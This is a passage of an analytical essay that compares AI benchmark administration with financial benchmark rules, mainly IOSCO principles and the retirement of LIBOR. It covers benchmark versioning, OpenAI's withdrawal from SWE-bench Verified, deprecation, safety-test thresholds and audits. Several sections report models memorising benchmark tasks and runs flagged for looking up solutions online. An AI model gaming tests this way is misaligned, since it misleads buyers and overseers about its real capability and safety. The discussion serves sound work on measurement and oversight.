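With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. This is sensible because Artificial Analysis can update the main index as buyers' needs change and still use the Progress Index for comparisons with the past.

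Ratings on AA-Briefcase, the office-work test with chess-style ratings, are also hard to compare over time because a model's rating can change whenever Artificial Analysis adds another model. The company freezes each model's index rating on the day it adds the model. This stops old totals from drifting, but two models added months apart may have been rated against different sets of models. Raschka, who publishes his own gallery of models, warns that because of the freeze, the displayed category scores may not average out to the official total.

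### How METR and Epoch AI handled old results

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and, at the same time, replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from Britain's AI Security Institute. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

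To separate the effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation explained most of the overall change. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, switched to a new harness and a new edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in the same release. Without a cross-check like METR's, nobody can tell how much each change affected a model's score.

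METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. Because horizons mostly rose for recent models and fell for old ones, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grew about 6.9-fold a year rather than 4.6-fold.

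The new estimates were mostly within METR's earlier margins of error. But METR admits that those margins allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it didn't select them by a rigid rule. It published the data for both versions and keeps both on its website, so users can see the effect of the change.

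Epoch AI keeps a dated log for its SWE-bench Verified results. On February 12, 2026, it released version 2.0.0, with a new harness and higher limits on how much text a model may process. It reran key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its main chart now shows only results from that version onwards. By March 6 it had released three smaller updates, and it recorded that it expected none of them to affect existing scores. Readers can therefore tell from the version number whether two results are comparable, which is most of what a definition of material change should achieve. Neither METR nor Epoch mentioned a consultation.

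*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers took a simpler route that month and ran the current generation of models afresh with one harness and one prompt. This avoids linking but is expensive, and Willison notes that the organisers rarely update the leaderboard.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The method resembles test equating in that it estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. New results can therefore change the scores of models tested long ago. Consulting users about every new result would be impractical, but the administrator should keep dated copies of the index, and a contract that names a score on it should also name the date of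 the edition.

### Three versions of FrontierCode

Cognition's FrontierCode went through three versions in under five months. Version 1.1 scores any run flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up the solution, as zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. That is a material change even if every task stays the same, because a model that used to find answers online can lose the points it earned that way. Epoch lists the results for versions 1.1 and 2.0 separately.

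Version 2.0, with 132 tasks, came out on October 27, 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 15% of the weight in the Intelligence Index the same day. The test was written by a company that sells a coding agent, and users had no chance to look for faults in it before it helped determine which model ranked first.

### Whether there is time to consult

Many AI benchmarks would not last the fourteen months that MSCI took. Even three months may be too long. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that six labs had a model scoring above 50 on the company's index in mid-July, up from two in early June. The company has recently revised the index so often that, at the same pace, a three-month consultation on one version would end about four versions later. Delay also favours labs that have learned to exploit the old test. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis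 v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

But IOSCO sets no minimum consultation period, and two weeks might be enough for an AI index. The administrator can also consult while it is still building the new version. Artificial Analysis had been working on version 5 for months by early September, so it could have published the proposed categories and weights then without delaying the release.

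Early notice is risky because labs can use it to prepare. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, is not one of the private tests, so a lab that knew in September that it was coming could have spent seven weeks training on similar tasks. Traders similarly buy a company's shares before it joins an index that funds must match. An administrator can limit the damage by consulting on categories and weights while keeping the tasks secret.

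Labs would also lobby. Opus 5.5 beat Astra on FrontierCode and lost to it on Terminal-Bench-Science, so Anthropic would have wanted more weight on the first test and OpenAI more on the second. But labs can already lobby in private, and a published summary of the comments would let users see who had asked for what.

Publishing both versions for a few months would remove much of the conflict between updating quickly and giving users notice. Buyers could use the harder test immediately, while anyone with a contract tied to the old one would have time to amend the contract. The administrator would have to run new models on both versions during the overlap, but the results would also provide the data for linking them. Under the principle of proportionality, a small academic benchmark that few people rely on could follow a much lighter procedure, perhaps just a version number beside every score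 and a dated log of changes.

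## Retiring a benchmark and naming its replacement

Version numbers and overlapping editions help only while a benchmark is worth revising. A benchmark can stop being worth revising because the market it measured has almost vanished or the leading models have seen the answers. The administrator then has to end it, and everyone whose contract or safety policy refers to it will need a replacement.

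### A plan written in advance

Under Principle 13, administrators should publish a written plan for ending a benchmark, even if they don't expect to need it. The plan should be more thorough if many contracts depend on the benchmark or if its end could disrupt the economy. Under Principle 5, the oversight body approves the procedure, including how the administrator will consult users.

IOSCO suggests that the plan explain how the administrator would choose a replacement. The new benchmark should resemble the old one as closely as practical, for example in the length of the loans and the creditworthiness of the borrowers, and the administrator should consider the usual difference between the two figures. The plan can have both benchmarks run in parallel for a time, so that old contracts can expire while new ones use the replacement. IOSCO also suggests covering how much notice users will get,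 given the length of their contracts, and what the administrator will do if it can't find a suitable replacement.

An administrator can't rewrite its users' contracts, so IOSCO wants it to encourage users to include a fallback in case the benchmark ends or materially changes. Without a fallback, a borrower and a lender may have no agreed way to calculate the interest.

### Why LIBOR could not continue

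In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then chief executive of Britain's FCA, announced that the regulator would stop supporting LIBOR after 2021. He did so because banks had largely stopped making the kind of loan that LIBOR measured, not because he suspected new wrongdoing. Bailey (2017) explained in *The future of LIBOR* that the administrator appointed after the scandal, ICE Benchmark Administration, had set up an oversight committee, and that the banks had improved their controls. But he asked how "even the best run benchmark" could measure a market that was not active. For one of the rates, about a dozen banks submitted figures every business day of 2016, yet they made only fifteen loans of a suitable size between them all year.

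The banks disliked submitting estimates they could hardly check against real loans, and the FCA had spent years persuading them to stay. The law let the FCA compel them to submit, but for less time than the four or five years most of the banks thought it would take to move the world's contracts to other rates. So Bailey asked all 20 to continue voluntarily until the end of 2021, and the FCA announced later in 2017 that they had agreed.

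Users had little reason to be the first to leave LIBOR. Bailey found that people mostly chose it because everyone else did. He pointed to Switzerland, where users of a local rate called TOIS had long known it would not survive but began serious work on replacing it only after the authorities set an end date.

By 2021, LIBOR had shrunk from 150 rates to 35. The table gives the main dates in their retirement, most of them from the FCA's official history.

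| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2017 | Bailey announced the plan to support LIBOR only until the end of 2021 |
| October 23, 2020 | The derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA, published standard fallback terms |
| March 5, 2021 | The FCA announced when each of the 35 rates would end or stop being representative |
| December 31, 2021 | 24 rates ended; three sterling and three yen rates continued in "synthetic" form |
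| December 30, 2022 | The administrator published the synthetic yen rates for the last time |
| March 31, 2023 | Two of the synthetic sterling rates ended |
| June 30, 2023 | Banks stopped submitting dollar rates; two ended and three became synthetic |
| March 28, 2024 | The last sterling rate ended |
| September 30, 2024 | The last three dollar rates ended, and LIBOR with them |

The administrator calculated a synthetic rate by adding a fixed amount to a newer rate for the same currency, without any input from the banks. Contracts that nobody had managed to amend could therefore continue for a while.

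### Who could declare LIBOR unrepresentative

In March 2021, the FCA announced that the 35 LIBOR rates would end in one of two ways. Twenty-six would no longer be published. The other nine might still be published daily, but they would permanently stop representing the market (FCA, 2021).

A fallback that applied only if LIBOR disappeared would not have affected a contract tied to one of those nine. ISDA's terms also applied if the FCA found a rate unrepresentative. The FCA knew that its announcement would trigger such clauses and said so in the text. The announcement also fixed the adjustment that contracts would add to the replacement rate, according to Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021).

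The banks had given notice that they wanted to leave, and the administrator had given notice that it wanted to stop publishing the rate. But a public body that neither submitted figures nor owed interest at the rate made the finding that mattered legally.

Parliament then gave the FCA a stronger power. Once the FCA had found a "critical" benchmark permanently unrepresentative, it could order the administrator to calculate the benchmark differently. LIBOR was the only benchmark with that status in Britain. The FCA (2021) intended the power mainly for "tough legacy" contracts, which had no workable fallback and which the parties could not realistically amend in time. It would aim for a fair approximation of what LIBOR would have been, and intervene for as short a time as it could. Firms that the FCA regulated could not use the recalculated rate, known as synthetic LIBOR, in new contracts.

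### From LIBOR to SOFR

A group of private firms convened by the US Federal Reserve chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) to replace dollar LIBOR. SOFR measures the interest rate on overnight loans secured by US government debt. It is usually lower than LIBOR was, because a secured overnight loan is less risky for the lender than an unsecured three-month loan to a bank.

Replacing one rate with the other would therefore have given borrowers a discount. To prevent this, contracts added a fixed spread that reflected the past gap between the two rates:

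interest = loan × (SOFR + spread + margin) × ¼

For example, a company might have a $10 million loan at LIBOR plus 2% when three-month SOFR plus a spread of 0.26 percentage points replaces LIBOR. If three-month SOFR is 5.00%, the company pays 7.26% a year, or $181,500 for the quarter. Without the spread it would pay $175,000, and the lender would lose $6,500 every quarter because of a change that neither side had asked for.

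The spread matches the true gap only on average. If banks began to look risky and the gap rose to one percentage point, the lender would receive $18,500 less for the quarter than under LIBOR. Bailey thought ordinary borrowers would lose little from this, since a company gains nothing from paying more interest when its bank's credit gets worse. But the lower payment might matter to a bank whose own funding costs had risen.

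Congress passed a law in March 2022 for contracts whose terms did not solve the problem. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) distinguish three cases:

- If the contract named a clear replacement that did not depend on LIBOR, the two sides used it.
- If the contract named no replacement, or only one based on LIBOR or on asking banks for quotes, the law substituted SOFR plus the spread.
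- If the contract let someone choose the replacement, that person could do so, and the law protected anyone who chose SOFR plus the spread from lawsuits. If the person did not choose in time, the law made the same substitution.

Many older contracts had a fallback, but a poor one. Floating-rate notes, which are bonds whose interest follows a benchmark, often required someone to ask banks what they would charge to lend to each other, but by 2023 banks rarely made such loans. The American rules cancelled those polls and substituted SOFR for the same period plus the spread, according to Mayer Brown's *Fed Adopts Final Rule Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022). Most privately negotiated derivatives switched under ISDA's terms on the day the dollar submissions ended, as the FCA stated in FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*.

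Running the old and new rates in parallel also helped. American regulators told banks to stop writing new dollar LIBOR contracts after 2021, but the main dollar rates continued for another eighteen months, which let many old contracts expire.

An estimated $400 trillion of contracts once referred to LIBOR, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). In that announcement, the FCA's chief executive called LIBOR's end a "quiet regulatory success". He was judging his own organisation's work, but the last rates did end on schedule.

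### How OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024. On February 23, 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other labs to stop too.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or flaws in the test. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

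They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were missing from the problem statement. For example, the hidden tests for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code tried to load a function called get_annotation, so a working solution failed if its author had given the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. A task from the algebra library SymPy described one fault, but the original programmer had repaired three, and the tests checked all three. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

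OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that was not specified in the problem statement. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added that setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then tested models from Anthropic and Google and found that they had also memorised parts of the benchmark.

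Unfair tests and memorization make each other worse. An unfair test rejects a legitimate solution but accepts a memorized one, so higher scores near the top of the scale may mostly reflect memorization.

### A replacement that also failed

OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were ready. It had checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in the benchmark Pro was replacing, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. But OpenAI audited Pro's tasks for faults only after making the recommendation.

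On Pro's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then used software to flag 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher, working from AI agents' investigations of each flagged task, identified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five programmers separately examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro was broken and retracted its recommendation.

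That estimate also casts doubt on the top score. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those were broken. Some tests were probably too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The programmers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%. The earlier audit of Verified was unlikely to find weak tests because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

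IOSCO leaves it to administrators to set the criteria for a replacement. For an AI benchmark, one criterion should be that the replacement has already passed the kind of audit Verified had just failed. Such an audit is expensive, since reviewing each of 286 tasks five times takes 1,430 reviews. But labs and buyers that followed the recommendation had to change benchmarks twice. After the second audit, OpenAI named no replacement and hoped that others would build new benchmarks from scratch with experienced programmers.

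### A decision that bound nobody

OpenAI helped create Verified, later withdrew its support, recommended Pro and then retracted that recommendation, all while its own models competed on both benchmarks. A lab with this role can gain by dropping a test on which it trails or keeping one on which it leads. In this case the evidence was good, because OpenAI published detailed examples, some of which cast doubt on its own model's results. But no user or rival lab had a formal say in any of these decisions.

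The decisions also did not bind anyone outside OpenAI. The company could retire only its own use of Verified, although Ganhotra writes that it "retired" the benchmark. Anyone could still download the tasks, run a model and advertise the score. Epoch AI had released a new version of its set-up for running Verified eleven days before OpenAI's announcement.

Suppose a government department had promised a lab a bonus for scoring 80% on Verified, with a fallback that applied "if the benchmark ceases to exist". Because the tasks are still online, the fallback would never take effect, and the department would owe the bonus even if the model had memorized the tasks. AI benchmarks rarely disappear, so a useful fallback has to apply when a benchmark stops being representative. The contract also has to say who decides when that has happened, because no regulator has the power over AI benchmarks that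 the FCA has over financial ones.

### A proposal for deprecation

One proposal would give that power to public bodies, among others. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, set out how to tell people to stop using a benchmark, which software developers call deprecating it. They list seven reasons to do so:

| Reason | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Top models score near the maximum |
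| Contamination | Models have memorised the test |
| Statistical bias | A model can score well by always giving the commonest answer |
| Errors | Too many questions or answers are wrong |
| Obsolete task | Nobody needs the skill any more, or models have mastered it |
| Failed assumptions | The test simplifies the real task too much |
| Changed meaning | Words or social conventions have moved on since the authors wrote the test |

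By this list, OpenAI had at least two reasons to give up Verified. The paper deliberately sets no numerical limits and compares the reasons to case law, which develops as people apply it. That leaves room for judgement, but it also lets a lab argue that a benchmark it likes should not be retired yet.

An assessor reviews the benchmark, publishes a report with reasons, dates and alternatives, and then notifies users through the channels where they first found the benchmark. The assessor can also deprecate only part of a benchmark. In one study that the paper cites, researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole exam. An administrator could drop virology and keep the rest. Each edition would have its own permanent identifier, so that nobody could confuse scores from before and after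 the change.

Government agencies, industry groups and public-interest bodies could deprecate a benchmark themselves, which matters because academic authors often move on. In one of the paper's scenarios, a university group can no longer afford to maintain a test of whether models can help make dangerous chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to withdraw the test, gets no reply within a set period and adds it to a public list of deprecated benchmarks. Developers could appeal to a board of independent experts. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep such a list for safety tests and require labs to update their documents when a test is added.

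The paper also shows how hard it is to name a replacement. It includes a fictional notice that partly deprecates the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and sends users to SWE-bench Verified. In reality, OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that date.

The proposal would go too far if it stopped people from using a deprecated benchmark at all. A benchmark that is too easy for the best models may still distinguish between small models that run on a phone. San Joaquin and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing separate lists for different uses. They say less about how to handle contracts and policies that already name a deprecated benchmark. Dealing with existing contracts was the hardest part of ending LIBOR.

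### One gap or many

LIBOR's users could add a single spread because on any given day there was only one gap between LIBOR and SOFR for loans of a given length. Two AI benchmarks have a different gap for every model. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on the old and new versions of its coding test:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
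| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The median drop is 20.1 points. If a contract required 50% on version 1.1 and the buyer and seller copied the LIBOR method, the new requirement would be 29.9%. SWE-2 met the old requirement but would miss the new one by 6 points. The buyer and seller would do better to agree in advance that someone will set a new threshold after looking at results like these, and that models accepted under the old test will keep their status.

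They would also have to move much faster than LIBOR's users, who had more than four years between Bailey's speech and the first closures. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose about 7 points a month on average. At that rate, the best score on a benchmark would go from 50% to 80% in about four months. Administrators who wait for saturation before looking for a successor will have no time to run the two benchmarks side by side. They could instead commit to naming a candidate when the best score passes 50%, which would give users something like the fixed date that got the Swiss to start work.

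### When a safety test runs out

OpenAI also uses coding results in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and it warns in its report on Pro that faulty tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. Tests that reject correct work are more worrying here because they make a model look less capable than it is. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found in Verified could have limited a model that hadn't seen the answers to about 84%, so a policy that required precautions at 85% might never have taken effect. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it would more often cause a false alarm.

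In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored only 39.0% on the version that OpenAI built from newer flaws.

The new version was a sensible response to possible contamination, but it could have made a badly written safety rule ineffective. A policy that required extra safeguards for any model scoring 50% or more on ExploitBench would have covered Astra under the old version but not under the new one, although its ability to attack software had not changed. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the old version and only 11.5% on the new one, even after OpenAI revised that figure upwards. Because Sol was well above the old threshold, an equivalent threshold on the new version should be below 11.5%, and Astra is far above it.

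A fallback clause for that imaginary policy could have read:

> If any model scores above 90% on this test, or an audit finds faults in more than 10% of its tasks, [a named outside evaluator] will decide whether the test still represents the ability to attack real software. If the test does not, the evaluator will choose and audit a replacement, run at least three earlier models on both tests, and set a new threshold before testing the lab's next model. Until then, the extra safeguards remain in force for every model that has them and apply to any more capable successor.

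The percentages are open to argument, but it matters more that the lab doesn't decide when to retire the test and can't escape the safeguards by switching to a harder one. A low score on a sound test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Once every new model gets full marks, the test can no longer provide that evidence, so under the clause the danger is presumed to remain.

This could be unfair to a lab whose next model is harmless, because the lab would pay for safeguards while the evaluator worked on a replacement. The requirement would also give the lab a reason to help fund that work before the old test ran out. The lab might press the evaluator to accept a weak replacement quickly, so the clause requires an audit first.

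If no suitable replacement exists, the evaluator could ask experts to study the model directly. Their opinions would be harder to check than a score, just as banks' LIBOR estimates became harder to check when there were few actual loans to compare them with. The experts should therefore have to give their reasons in writing.

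## Audits, records and complaints

Written reasons help only if somebody keeps them and lets others check them. IOSCO's last four principles cover who can challenge a benchmark figure, who audits the administrator, which records it keeps and who may see them.

Under Principle 16, an administrator publishes a complaints procedure that is easy to use. A user can complain that the administrator misapplied its methodology on a particular day, or that it applied the methodology correctly and still published a figure that misrepresented the market. People who took no part in the disputed decision investigate the complaint and tell the complainant what they found. If the complaint changes a published figure, the administrator tells every user as soon as possible.

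The investigators can draw on the records that Principle 18 requires, which include questions about the data and the answers given. The administrator also keeps the documents from each complaint for at least five years, and regulators can request any of these records under Principle 19. Under Principle 17, audits should be more frequent if the administrator is large or its work is complex.

### Following the method and having the right method

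An audit can check whether the administrator followed its own methodology (conformity) or whether that methodology measures what users think it measures (validity).

A benchmark can pass a conformity audit and still be invalid. In 2016 an auditor might have confirmed that every bank on a LIBOR panel followed the code of conduct and that the administrator averaged the right quotes. But the banks made so few of the loans whose rates LIBOR was meant to reflect that even a correct calculation measured very little.

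Principle 17 formally covers audits of both conformity and validity. The auditor reports on whether the administrator follows its stated criteria and the IOSCO principles, which include two on validity (Principles 6 and 7). However, this auditor may be an employee of the administrator. If conflicts of interest call for an outside auditor, IOSCO asks that auditor to check only that the administrator followed its methodology. The administrators that users have most reason to doubt could therefore have no outside audit of validity.

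### Rates that passed their reviews

As dollar LIBOR came to an end, some American banks were unhappy with SOFR, because in a crisis their income from loans tied to it can fall just as their borrowing costs rise. *In the Wake of Libor, New AFX Leadership Turns Attention to Growth* (Hintze, 2023) gives an example from the head of the American Financial Exchange (AFX), where mostly regional banks lend to one another. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, SOFR dropped by 0.03 percentage points, while AFX's benchmark, Ameribor, rose by 0.50. Bankers call a benchmark like Ameribor a credit-sensitive rate, or CSR.

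The administrators of Ameribor and its main competitor, the Bloomberg Short-Term Bank Yield Index (BSBY), both advertised that they had passed independent reviews. Bloomberg (2021) announced in April that an unnamed global accounting firm had confirmed that BSBY adhered to the IOSCO principles, although the firm's final report was not yet available. The same month, AFX's *AMERIBOR® Forward Looking Term Rate Affirmed To Meet IOSCO Principles* (2021) announced that an independent reviewer, also unnamed, had found that its Term-30 rate complied with all nineteen principles.

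IOSCO was not reassured, and that September its *Statement on Credit Sensitive Rates* (2021) warned that showing compliance was "not a one-time exercise" and called for more attention to Principles 6 and 7. IOSCO then reviewed two credit-sensitive rates and two forward-looking versions of SOFR, and published its conclusions in its *Statement on Alternatives to USD Libor* (2023). The 2023 statement did not name the credit-sensitive rates, but *Boats against the current*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, identifies them as BSBY and Ameribor.

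IOSCO found that these two rates shared LIBOR's "inverted pyramid" problem, in which a few trades support a much larger volume of contracts. It was mainly concerned about data on commercial paper and certificates of deposit, two kinds of short-term debt that banks sell to investors. Banks sell little of either, at widely varying rates, and trading tends to shrink further in a crisis. SOFR, by contrast, is based on roughly $1 trillion of loans a day. IOSCO told the administrators, "as well as their auditors and independent consultants", to stop describing the two rates as IOSCO-compliant.

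AFX was surprised, because its auditors had judged it compliant. Hintze reports that it promised to address the concerns about "three of their 19 principles". Those were the only three that IOSCO had tested. AFX had a better argument about its daily rate, which it calculates from actual unsecured loans between banks. Only the longer-term version used the data that IOSCO criticised most. But the exchange handled only $1.5 billion of loans on August 8, 2023, and a fifth of that on May 1.

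Other supporters accused IOSCO of ignoring its own principles and failing to back up its conclusions, according to *CSRs fight for survival after 'damning' Iosco verdict* (2023), on the trade site Risk.net. They had a point about the evidence, because IOSCO sent its detailed findings only to the administrators, so outsiders could not compare them with the earlier reviews. The FSB (2023) nonetheless backed IOSCO and warned that using credit-sensitive rates could undo some of the progress in replacing LIBOR.

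The earlier reviewers may not have been careless. The announcements do not describe their tests, and the reviewers may have checked that each administrator had a sensible policy for days with few trades, while IOSCO compared the size of the market with how widely the rates were used. An inverted pyramid also gets worse as more contracts adopt a rate, so a benchmark that is sound at launch can become unsound as its use grows. IOSCO therefore suggested that administrators consider licensing the rates only for certain products or users. The use of an AI benchmark can also grow beyond what its evidence supports. A test with 50 questions may be good enough for a research paper but not for a government contract that pays a bonus based on the score.

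Bloomberg proposed closing BSBY in September 2023, confirmed the decision two months later and set the last publication for November 15, 2024, according to ISDA's *Future Cessation of the Bloomberg Short-Term Bank Yield Index* (2023). Its stated reason was that few financial products used BSBY and it expected little growth, according to the LSTA (2023), a trade association for the loan market. Another Risk.net article, *Bloomberg calls time on BSBY* (2023), connected the closure with IOSCO's verdict. Both explanations are plausible, because a bank has little reason to adopt a rate that regulators distrust.

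Ameribor survived, and American law still allowed banks to use it regardless of IOSCO's view. ICE, a large exchange operator, bought AFX, moved the rate to its own index business, and said more than 1,000 institutions used Ameribor (ICE, 2025). A few months earlier, however, *Credit-sensitive Libor replacements still seek traction* (Hintze, 2025) had found that credit-sensitive rates were still struggling to attract users.

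IOSCO's intervention seems to have changed what at least one reviewer looked for. In February 2024 the consultants IBM Promontory examined AXI, a measure of banks' borrowing costs that IOSCO had not reviewed. According to SOFR Academy's *IBM Promontory completes review of credit spreads*, they concentrated on the three principles in IOSCO's review, considered the inverted pyramid risk, and concluded that AXI appeared to meet all three principles. Theirs was a "limited assurance" review, which involves less checking than a full audit.

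### A trail that travels with the score

The AI benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro could have passed a conformity audit, because their faulty tests ran exactly as written. OpenAI found the faults through validity audits.

Ganhotra proposes a rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
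- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit
- what the administrator did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

An AI benchmark needs both IOSCO's audit trail, a private file for auditors and regulators, and Ganhotra's, a public statement about validity. For a hidden test, the public version could give the number of tasks with undisclosed requirements without listing the requirements.

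The second score would be especially useful. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about the two SWE-bench tests but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can separate the sound tasks from the broken ones. If about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, the best model's score on the sound tasks could be from 72% to 100%, depending on which tasks it passed.

Ganhotra would hold labs' internal benchmarks to the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about how it had composed or checked the test. A buyer can learn only that the new model outscored the old one on a test the buyer cannot assess.

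### When the audit is wrong

An audit can contain mistakes of its own. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded what went wrong when they tested the validity of five safety benchmarks on two small open-weight models, Qwen and Mistral. They edited 200 questions from each benchmark in three ways. Changing the layout or rewording a question should barely affect the score, whereas changing the thing the question tests usually should. To compare the effects, they calculated

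ratio = average change from edits to the meaning ÷ larger of the average changes from layout and rewording

They set the denominator to at least 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. A high ratio suggests that a model responds to what a question means rather than how it looks. The table shows the five kinds of failure they found.

| Failure | What happened | What a reader might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
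| Edits never reached the model | The scoring program ignored new labels on the answer options in two benchmarks | Relabelling has no effect on the model |
| Software misread the answers | It recognised only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong | Qwen knows less than it does |
| Scoring contradicted the benchmark's design | Mistral scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs because the program counted the more stereotyped sentence as correct | Mistral is almost free of bias |
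| Error bars were wrong | An early version treated each question and its edited copy as unrelated | The result is more or less certain than it really is |
| The ratio didn't suit the benchmark | On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different social group, so its ratio is low | BBQ is broken |

Li and colleagues introduced one of the bugs while fixing another. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, their new program searched for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. It usually found neither and used a default answer instead. Changes to layout and wording then appeared to have no effect, while edits to the meaning changed the score by 0.2 only because they changed the correct answer. The formula gave a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20, which looks excellent even though the program had mostly ignored the model's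 predictions.

One study proposes six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of the study's ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because two of the checks were not fully implemented. The study shows that a plausible number is poor evidence that an audit worked, but as a single audit of two small models, it can't show how common such failures are.

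Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of their own mistakes. For each bug, the auditor would explain how it was found, what false result a reader would have seen, whether an earlier fix had caused it, and how much the new fix changed the result. This resembles IOSCO's rule on recording departures from normal procedure, except that the record would be public.

### Auditing the company instead

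Most proposals for auditing AI concern the labs rather than the benchmarks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should assess a company's safety and security as a whole, including its computing hardware, its management and the models it uses only internally. An audit of one safe product could miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. They define four levels of assurance that indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

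| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, and some internal information | Now |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' inner workings, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| 3: high | Several years | All models in full, and any other area of concern | Not yet |
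| 4: very high | Continuous | Enough of the company to detect deliberate deception | Not yet |

The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI developers in general, and that the leading ones move to the second soon. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

None of these levels describes how far to trust a benchmark. A company could pass a thorough audit while advertising its score on a faulty test. But the second level would help with scores that labs produce themselves, because the auditor would rerun a sample of the lab's tests and check that the tested models match the ones on sale. That check could have caught Meta's use of a special version of Maverick on Arena.

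Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have the final say on the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. IOSCO's review of credit-sensitive rates is a good argument for such a body, because IOSCO contradicted the private reviewers but could only ask them to stop making the claim.

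Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would also lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. Benchmark auditors could copy this rule directly. Their certificate would name the version, the harness and the uses they considered, and it would lapse if the harness changed.

### What an AI administrator would keep

IOSCO's list of records needs some translation for AI:

| Record | What an auditor could check |
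|---|---|
| Every version of each task and its tests, with dates | Whether all models on a leaderboard faced the same test |
| The exact model, settings and harness for each run | Whether customers can buy the model that earned the score |
| Full transcripts, including failed and abandoned runs | Whether a model looked up the answer, or a run crashed |
| The grader's version and its verdict on each answer | Whether the same answer always got the same mark |
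| Tasks and runs left out, with reasons and who decided | Whether exclusions favoured one lab |
| Messages, calls and payments between the administrator and labs | Whether a decision followed pressure or a sale |

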